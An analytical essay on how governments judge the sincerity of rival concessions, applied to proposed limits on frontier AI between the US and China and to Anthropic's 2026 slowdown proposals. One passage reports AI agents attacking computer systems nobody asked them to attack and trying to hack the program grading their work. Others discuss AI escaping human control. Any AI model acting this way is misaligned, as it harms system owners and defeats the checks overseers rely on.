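A state that makes concessions because it is weak can still be sincere, and the main doubt is how long its restraint will last. Dulles may have been right that weakness prompted particular Soviet concessions, just as economic need prompted Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988. Dulles could have tested his explanation by predicting which concessions Moscow would withdraw once its position improved.

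Holsti's evidence is limited because a Secretary of State speaks in public to reassure allies and persuade Congress. In private, Dulles could be more flexible. In March 1958, for example, he proposed a two-year halt to American nuclear tests. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union after Stalin's death in 1953, but not until 1956. Dulles's view could therefore change, but slowly enough that he misread a rival for three years during arms talks.

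### One signal, several readings

Even a reassuring act that an insincere rival would avoid may fail to persuade the people it is meant for. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who revised their views most after such an act were those who needed reassurance least, so these acts pushed opinions further apart.

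Two observers who start with the same trust in a rival can still draw different conclusions from the same offer. In the earlier example of a freeze offer, an observer who thinks that insincere governments seldom make such offers will come to trust the rival far more than one who thinks that most of them do. To convince the second observer, a proposer has to find out which acts that person thinks an insincere government would avoid.

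The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found similar disagreements inside governments. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports covering the collapse of détente under President Carter, the end of the Cold War under Reagan, and Britain's dealings with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, extends this work.

Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers watched the same Soviet actions and came to different conclusions. During 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, decided that Soviet military help for Ethiopia was part of a larger plan of expansion. The Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was merely exploiting an opportunity, and Carter broadly agreed with him. In 1979 reports of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which turned out to have been there since 1962, strengthened Brzezinski's view but did not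 persuade the other two.

Carter changed his mind only when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they had reached an honest understanding. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo attributes the change partly to this personal sense of betrayal. Vance, who had the same facts, still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

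In their joint reports, American intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions mostly from the size and quality of Soviet forces, and hardly mentioned actions such as interventions abroad. The agencies had spent years learning to count weapons, which were easier to track than a leader's plans. The agencies that rated Soviet forces higher also expected a more aggressive Soviet foreign policy. Carter, Brzezinski and Vance, by contrast, almost never cited the Soviet military build-up to explain their views of Soviet intentions.

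These cases are stronger evidence that people pay attention to different things than that anyone reasoned badly. Brzezinski took office with a darker view of the Soviet Union than Carter or Vance, and people who start with different beliefs can reasonably disagree about new evidence. Yarhi-Milo notes that a clear test of bias would compare people who started with the same beliefs and uncertainty. She did not try to establish who had judged Soviet intentions correctly.

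A government making an offer may need to convince both intelligence analysts and political leaders. Analysts may give little weight to a pledge that removes nothing they can count, and a president may be unmoved by a list of scrapped tanks. Gorbachev's 1988 cuts changed the CIA's forecast within months but did not impress Brent Scowcroft. President Bush telephoned Gorbachev before making his own nuclear cuts in 1991, which gave Gorbachev personal contact that a published list of weapons could not.

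Group discussion may not correct these errors. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and changed their view less when given new information. The experiment concerned resolve rather than sincerity, but a committee that starts by calling an offer a trick could be similarly slow to revise that judgment.

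### Believing what one hopes

A judge can also trust an offer because the alternative is too unpleasant. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany to prevent a war over Czechoslovakia. After his first meeting with Hitler, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Hitler signed the Munich agreement at the end of that month and broke it in March 1939 by occupying Prague. Chamberlain had kept rearming Britain in the meantime, so his government did not rely entirely on his impression of Hitler.

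Meetings are risky evidence of sincerity because a leader remembers a handshake more easily than a report on tank production, and a rival can rehearse a friendly manner with little effort. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on meetings and often ignore their own experts' evaluations. Carter trusted Brezhnev for six months after they met in Vienna.

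Hawks have long accused their opponents of wishful thinking. In a Heritage Foundation report, *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, Baroch (1982) described American policy towards the Soviet Union as a series of unrealistic hopes, from the euphoria of the wartime alliance to détente in the 1970s. The mirror-image fallacy is the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. The warning is fair, but a judge who treats every improvement as an illusion will miss real ones, such as the two governments' 1987 agreement to destroy an entire class of missiles.

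Whether misplaced trust or misplaced suspicion does more harm depends partly on inspection. In the earlier trust example, misplaced trust did a government twice as much harm as misplaced suspicion, so wishful thinking was the greater danger. Once inspectors could give early warning, misplaced suspicion did more harm.

### Guards against misjudgement

A ministry can start by judging the text of a proposal separately from its author. It gives the proposal to two groups of analysts, removes the author's name from one group's copy, and asks both to estimate the burden on each side. If the estimates differ, the group that saw the name has to point to the clause that justifies the difference. The ministry then adds what it knows about the author's record, counting it only once.

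A government judging a famous proposal cannot hide who made it, but it can check whether it ever asked for the same terms itself. In May 1955, American officials could have found the Soviet troop ceilings in the West's own proposals. This check helps a government judge how burdensome the terms are, but not whether the proposer is sincere, because a government that means to cheat can still offer fair terms.

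Judges should also write down in advance what would change their minds. In February 1978 Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. Such a table is more useful if officials fill it in before the rival acts. They can list what they would expect over the next year from a sincere rival and from an insincere one. If the two lists are the same, the officials have no test of sincerity and should admit it. American intelligence had made a specific forecast before Gorbachev's speech of December 1988, so its analysts could see that they had been wrong.

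Asking each adviser for a written estimate before the group meets would preserve disagreements that a confident first speaker might suppress. Each estimate should give one probability that the rival wants the offer accepted and another that it would comply. An adviser who doubts only the rival's motives may then find the case for refusing weaker than it seemed.

The judges should also ask how their own offers look to the rival. But in experiments in China and the United States, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found that taking the other side's perspective calmed people less than scholars had assumed, and could backfire when people felt threatened. A narrower exercise may be safer, in which an official lists what the rival would gain and lose from the offer and drafts the reply that the rival would publish. Eisenhower would have seen from such a draft in August 1958 that he, too, was offering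 to stop testing just after finishing a large series of tests.

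## What limits on frontier AI would cost the United States and China

Governments and companies have proposed at least five kinds of limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The widest is a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others would cap the computing power developers use to train a model, temporarily slow all developers, require tests before release, or reserve certain military decisions for humans. How much each limit would burden the United States and China depends on who is ahead, who has the chips, and what each country wants from AI.

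### How far behind China is

Chinese models trail American ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common scale on 3 December 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows daily until the next Chinese release.

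The lag is longer by other measures. The research group Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap also varies by skill. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2% on hacking tests in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

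Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). On Raschka's scale, Kimi was about 8% below the best American model, which was equivalent to a lag of three months. None of these figures covers models that companies have built but not released.

### Chips and money

The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone has about a quarter. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported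 figures from a Chinese academician in September that suggest a smaller gap, with China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. He may have been counting more than AI chips.

Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reported in May that apparently none of the Nvidia H200 chips Washington was willing to sell had reached China, because Beijing had restricted their purchase.

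Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold for significant compute is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by frontier standards. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of another) could widen China's lag to as much as nine months.

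China is building its own supply of AI chips. Domestic chips now have more than half of its market, although Nvidia still dominates frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports $532 billion of planned investment over five years and a plan by the Chinese company DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one site. China also has an advantage in electricity, while American data centres struggle to get enough power (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*).

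The 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold American lead in compute was worth one to two years. China's measured lag is shorter, probably in part because Chinese developers learn from American models and research. If so, the lag could grow quickly once they lose access to either chips or models.

Investors in the two countries also favour different parts of the AI industry. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a conference in June that American capital goes to the top model companies while Chinese capital goes to applications and industry. Asia Times (2026) quoted him as saying that China's advantage "was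 never about building the largest model" but lay in its many factories and uses for AI.

### Is China racing for general AI?

If Beijing does not want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, China would lose little from a ban on anything more advanced. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have exaggerated the race, partly to win contracts and avoid regulation. It notes that AI+, China's main national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's compute into one project, as a state-led push for AGI would probably require. It has also refused to let companies buy H200 chips, whereas a government in a hurry to build AGI would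 have taken every chip it could get.

Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although their companies spend far less than American ones. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that China is competing on cheaper models, wider use and robots, but also wants to keep pace with the best American models. American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models to keep up.

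China's current spending does not show what it would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories short of chips and capital. If China focused on factories because it lacked the chips and capital to race for AGI, it might change course once it had them. The planned data centres would be useful for either aim. The claim that China is not racing for AGI is therefore well supported as a description of the government's published plans, but doubtful for the laboratories and weak as a forecast.

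### The AI burden ledger

| Limit | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | The goal its leading companies are spending most on | Little in its official plans, more in its laboratories' |
| Cap on training compute | Much of the use of its larger chip supply | Little until its own training runs reach the cap |
| Shared slowdown | Income and progress, but not its lead | Progress, and time to catch up |
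| Testing before release | About 1% of training costs, plus some delay | Similar sums, plus secrecy if foreigners do the testing |
| Human control of military decisions | Some speed, and some use of its better models | Some speed, and some use of mass-produced drones |

A ban on superintelligence seems to burden the United States more than China, but that depends on how the ban defines the word. American officials now use it for AI in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". A ban that used the word this broadly would stop the factory systems that Beijing cares about most.

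A compute cap would leave American companies free to use their spare chips to serve customers, which would partly substitute for training larger models. It would also favour whoever gets more out of the same chips. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence as saying that Chinese firms follow a leaner approach than American ones. Astral Codex Ten denies that Chinese models are more efficient and attributes most claims of greater efficiency to bad chip accounting. If Bloomberg's analysts are right, a cap would favour China even after both countries reached it.

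Inspectors counting chips in American data centres could learn trade secrets. In China, they could also find smuggled American chips and learn how short of compute the country is. Khrushchev similarly feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness.

Testing is the least burdensome of the four civilian limits. Astral Codex Ten estimated that it would add about 1% to training costs, including delay, and allowed another 1% for later rules on audits and chip location. Together these would reduce a tenfold American lead in compute to about 9.8-fold. It also cited an estimate that selling China advanced chips freely would cut the lead to about twofold. An American politician who opposes testing because of China but supports chip sales is therefore worrying about the smaller loss.

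Chinese companies must already register their models with the government before release, so a domestic test would add little burden. The consequences of failing a test matter more. If testers could block models that are too good at hacking, the July scores suggest they would block American models first. A test before release would also leave companies free to use untested models internally, which would help whichever company has the best unreleased model.

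The military rule could be barely restrictive or quite burdensome, depending on what it covers. Few commanders want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so both sides would give up little under a rule limited to that. A rule that also covered how drones choose targets would restrict one of China's likely strengths, putting slightly weaker models into very large numbers of machines. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance without seeing its command systems.

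### A pause and a ceiling compared

Suppose both countries improve their models by one level a month and China is three months behind, so the United States starts at level 0 and China at −3. If both pause for 12 months, they stay at those levels, and the American lead is still three months when work resumes.

A fixed ceiling at level 6 works differently. The United States reaches it after six months and has to stop. China keeps going and draws level after nine months, three months after the leader got there. American negotiators might therefore accept a pause and refuse a ceiling, even though both apply the same rule to each side. Other assumptions change the result:

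| Arrangement | American level after 12 months | Chinese level after 12 months | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 12-month pause | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Ceiling at 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ceiling at 6, chip shortage halves Chinese progress | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Pause, China works in secret at a third of normal speed | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Pause, the United States works in secret at a third of normal speed | 4 | −3 | 7 |
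| Pause, China copies published models at half speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If China progressed at half its normal rate, it would need 18 months to reach the ceiling instead of nine. Chip controls could therefore make a ceiling more acceptable to Washington, and for the same reason Beijing might demand an end to the controls before agreeing to one.

Chips also matter during a pause if both sides can keep installing them. Suppose the United States uses a year-long pause to build more data centres and then advances by 1.5 levels a month while China still advances by one. The American lead doubles from three levels to six within six months. If China's chip factories and power stations instead gain more from the delay, and China then advances by 1.25 levels a month while the United States advances by one, China catches up in a year. The American advantage in new chips is larger now than it may be in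 2030, so Washington has reason to prefer a short pause and Beijing a long one.

Either side would gain four levels in a year by working in secret at a third of normal speed. That would be enough for China to take the lead, as would any speed above a quarter of normal. The United States would already be ahead, but it might find cheating easier to hide, because a secret training run of a given size would use a smaller share of its compute than of China's.

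A pause that stops large training runs but allows distillation acts as a ceiling, because a follower can keep improving until it matches the best published model. In the example, China does so in six months. American companies could prevent this by keeping their best models private, but they would lose sales. Private models also make the starting gap uncertain. If American companies had unreleased models three months ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies had none, China would catch up six months after the leader reached a ceiling.

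The example assumes that China would stay three months behind without a deal. If the new controls would otherwise widen the gap to nine months, a pause that also suspended their effect would keep China from falling another six months behind. Beijing would then have a selfish reason to want the pause, and Washington would give up a larger lead as well as the time spent paused.

### Different burdens inside each country

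A pause would cost a leading company income but preserve its lead, while a ceiling would let its competitors catch up. Followers would therefore prefer a ceiling. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, so Amazon would have more to gain from a ceiling than Anthropic would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This could also suit a leader if it kept everyone's position fixed.

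*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A limit would affect few American firms, but each has a great deal to lose and the means to lobby. It would affect many Chinese firms, but the party-state has more power over them, and Chan recalls its crackdown on internet companies. So Beijing might accept a limit that DeepSeek would hate, and an American president could struggle to deliver one even if most of the public wanted it.

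Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring them to withdraw dangerous models would in practice stop them from publishing any model that might turn out to be dangerous. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China has the strongest open-weight models, so a ban would have heavily burdened Chinese developers and the many companies elsewhere that build on their work.

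States without frontier laboratories would have no training runs to cancel, but they would lose whatever benefits later models might have brought them. They would also share in any gain in safety. Many could do well under a ceiling, since cheap open models would soon reach it. They are more likely to object to their lower rank. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, accused Washington of seeking rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. India made a similar complaint about the test ban in 1996. Countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres for foreign customers, also bear part of the burden of the November chip rule without having agreed to it.

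### When a party fears its own AI

The analysis so far treats advanced AI as something valuable that a party gives up. But a party that thinks such AI could escape human control and harm everyone, including its builder, must subtract that danger from the value. If the danger is greater than the value, the party gains from its own restraint.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a country, lacking it while the rival has it is worth −15, and a disaster is worth −200. Each country that builds it creates an independent 10% chance of disaster. If the rival has stopped, the country can expect 10 − 20 = −10 from building and 0 from stopping, so it should stop. If the rival builds, the chance of disaster is 19% if the country also builds and 10% if it stops. It can then expect 10 − 38 = −28 from building and −15 − 20 = −35 from stopping, so it should build, although it would be much better off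 if neither did.

| Chance of disaster from each builder | If the rival stops | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build | Build |
| 10% | Stop | Build |
| 20% | Stop | Stop |

At 10% the country is sincere in Kydd's sense, and by his formula it should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is at least 7/(7 + 10), or about 0.41. A government or company that warns of disaster but keeps building is therefore not necessarily lying. At 20%, however, the country should stop whatever its rival does, so a builder that claims the risk is that high either values the technology more than this example assumes or does not believe its own figure.

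A country can also reach the middle row without much fear. If it put the chance of disaster at only 1% but valued superintelligence at 1 instead of 10, it would still stop if its rival did, because the expected harm of 2 would exceed the value. Beijing's published plans fit that position better than great alarm. Such restraint would last only while the country valued superintelligence so little, and a striking American success could change that.

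## Calls by American AI companies to slow down, and how they were received

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on training. Elon Musk signed the letter, and Nevada business records soon showed that he had registered an AI company, which became xAI, earlier in March. His company had no model to hold back, so a pause would have let it hire staff and buy chips while OpenAI's training was paused. This was a good reason to suspect Musk's motives, but not a good reason to dismiss the letter, because thousands of other people signed it too, and many of them, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had no company that stood to gain.

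In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed again, as did public figures from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon. Most signatories were not building superintelligence and would have lost nothing under a ban. The heads of the leading American AI companies, who had a great deal to lose, did not sign.

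The next call came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list of signatories, posted that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous. Nearly a quarter apparently thought it unwise to give their names, which suggests that the 867 who did were taking some risk. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and signing did not require them to give up any work.

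### What Amodei asked for in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His announcement drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down.

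Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

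His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

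"Pacing" in this sense is much weaker than a moratorium. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also promised that companies could gain this time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead, in effect presenting the burden as small.

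China would have borne a larger burden. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres in other countries. He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Washington partly met the last request in November, when its rule on remote access to chips took effect.

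In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Amodei argued that a race between equals is the most dangerous kind, because if the United States and China are level, each has every reason to keep pushing ahead. On this view, a lead gives the leader room to slow down.

The example from the last section shows that the effect of an American slowdown depends heavily on chip controls. Both countries normally improve by one level a month, and the United States starts three levels ahead. If only American companies slow down, to two-thirds of that speed, they gain 8 levels in a year while China gains 12, and China finishes one level ahead. If chip controls also halve Chinese progress, China gains only 6, and the American lead grows to five levels. If both countries slow to two-thirds speed without new controls, the lead stays at three. Chip controls could therefore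 make an American slowdown safe for Washington, but by slowing China more than the United States slowed itself.

### The November sequel

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself took some first steps towards these rules.

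The sequel called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still wanted talks with China, "while also holding the line on export controls".

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. He had said something similar at Davos in January, when he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were open to slowing down a little if Chinese firms agreed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. The December offer is compatible with the November essay if Amodei thinks such a freeze is very unlikely, but in that case the offer carries little expected burden. The condition itself is reasonable. It is not a joker by Nogee's first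 test, because a pause that China ignored could quickly give China the lead.

Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all endorsed the September essay within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). The endorsements did not commit any company to a particular speed, but three of Anthropic's main competitors would have had reason to object if they had thought the plan would simply keep Anthropic in front.

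### How China replied

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, described Amodei's essay as a call for companies to slow down and did not mention chips. The Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) presented Guo's remarks as a response to the call to curb China. The difference matters because a government can object to chip controls without rejecting a slowdown.

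Beijing's harshest official statement that month was the commerce ministry's response to a warning from three American security agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, but that remark came from the ministry's response to the warning. The ministry made it on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, as China News Service reported at the time.

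In the same statement, the ministry spokesperson accused certain American AI companies of using their strong position to impose sweeping regional restrictions on users, which fits Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. But the spokesperson also said that China was willing to discuss AI risks with the American government on equal terms, and that the two presidents had already agreed to such a dialogue. Anyone who relied on the misdated quotation would think Beijing had rejected the slowdown more firmly than it had.

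Chinese researchers responded to the essay in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology policy, thought it contradictory to say that pacing AI would require China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's on price and performance, so the restrictions would protect Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people see its product as decisive for national security.

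These objections amount to more than reactive devaluation, although a newspaper with a different agenda might have found other experts. The critics could point to the clauses they disliked, and Amodei had said explicitly that he wanted the lead to grow. Xiang's charge of contradiction is less convincing, since a government can restrict a rival now and negotiate later, though this is a poor way to win the rival's trust.

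Distrust went beyond officials and state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu expected AI to match his programming skills within a year, but thought slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". One blog post cannot represent Chinese AI researchers, but Liu disliked the race and still did not want Anthropic to lead the way out of it.

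### How Americans replied

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before the essay appeared. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted him and argued that the government should at least try talking to China about the pace of AI development, starting with an emergency line and a shared definition of the threats that would justify slowing down. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

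Bessent was describing a Prisoner's Dilemma. He may be right, but a government that rules out a pause won't learn whether its rival would have accepted one. According to Global Times, he also said that keeping the American lead was critical. A pause that both countries kept would preserve that lead, so the lead is a reason to refuse a pause only if he wants it to grow. In that case the two countries are closer to Deadlock.

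President Trump also posted repeatedly that week about the need to win the race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Within a few days, some critics had condemned the plan as a gift to China and others as an attack on China, with each side focusing on the half that would burden its own country.

A deeper objection, in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that Amodei wanted the United States to have a commanding lead in advanced AI while warning that such AI might escape human control. The lead would be of little use if the United States could not control what it built. Bauschard also asked how China would react to an American advantage that large. Amodei could answer that a lead gives the United States time to make its AI safe, but this works only if it uses that time for safety instead of trying to extend the lead.

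Other American critics worried more about the companies than about China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has steered its regulator into serving the industry's interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to help sellers and harm customers.

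The suspicion that these calls serve the companies' own interests has some economic logic. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model this year, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to wait a year, each keeps its customers and puts off the expense, while the customers make do with older models. The companies would gain from this agreement even if AI were harmless, so their support for it is weak evidence that they fear AI.

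### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Anthropic had a lot to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve its lead. The chip controls would burden its Chinese competitors, whose open models are often cheaper. Rules on audits and risk assessments would be easier to meet for a company that already had compliance staff than for one just reaching the frontier.

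Anthropic had also said openly that it wanted to preserve the American lead, urging Washington in May 2026 to act against chip smuggling and distillation to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In a second piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the sale of shares. He also doubted that private evaluators could restrain a company as banking supervisors do, since only the supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

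Amodei's record contains some evidence against a purely selfish reading. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. In 2023 he did not join the call for a pause, although Anthropic was behind OpenAI and a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have let it catch up. That is hard to explain if he supports slowdowns whenever they suit his company, though he might have feared a pause because Anthropic was young and looking for investors.

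In December 2025, nine months before the essay, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Because Anthropic already held this position, the chip controls are less likely to be a joker, a condition added to make China refuse a slowdown. It also means that Anthropic was trying to hold China back well before it proposed to slow itself.

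The November proposals would also limit those who made them. A power to block risky training would probably affect the leading companies first, because they train the most capable models. Under a compulsory wait, Anthropic would sometimes have to keep its best model out of the research where it would be most useful.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This claim is harder to weigh, because some of those sacrifices could reflect either concern about safety or a wish to preserve the American lead. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers lost Anthropic sales, but it also kept a strong model away from China. Delaying a model while an American competitor was about to release one would be better evidence of concern about safety.

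Coxon's resignation weakens the idea that the warnings are only marketing. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. If the warnings were a sales pitch, they should sound more fearful in public than in private. Coxon had just given up his job and was attacking the company, so he had little reason to flatter it. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10% within ten years, according to Trent. As in the last section's example, a company can honestly fear disaster at roughly that level of risk and still build as long as its rivals do.

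If the critics are right that a slowdown among American companies would protect Anthropic's lead and save it money, Anthropic has good reason to want a slowdown and to comply with it. Their best arguments therefore make the domestic half of the offer more credible. They also give Congress good reason to check the terms, because a company can sincerely support a rule that harms its customers or smaller competitors.

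### What would tell the two readings apart

The details of the waiting period would be a useful test of a company's sincerity. Congress would have to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model. If it compared each new model with the best one anywhere, mostly the leader would have to wait, and followers could use the time to catch up. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, followers would have to wait too, and the companies' ranking would change less. A company that cares mainly about safety should be willing to accept either version, while one that cares mainly about its position would oppose the first for as long as it was ahead.

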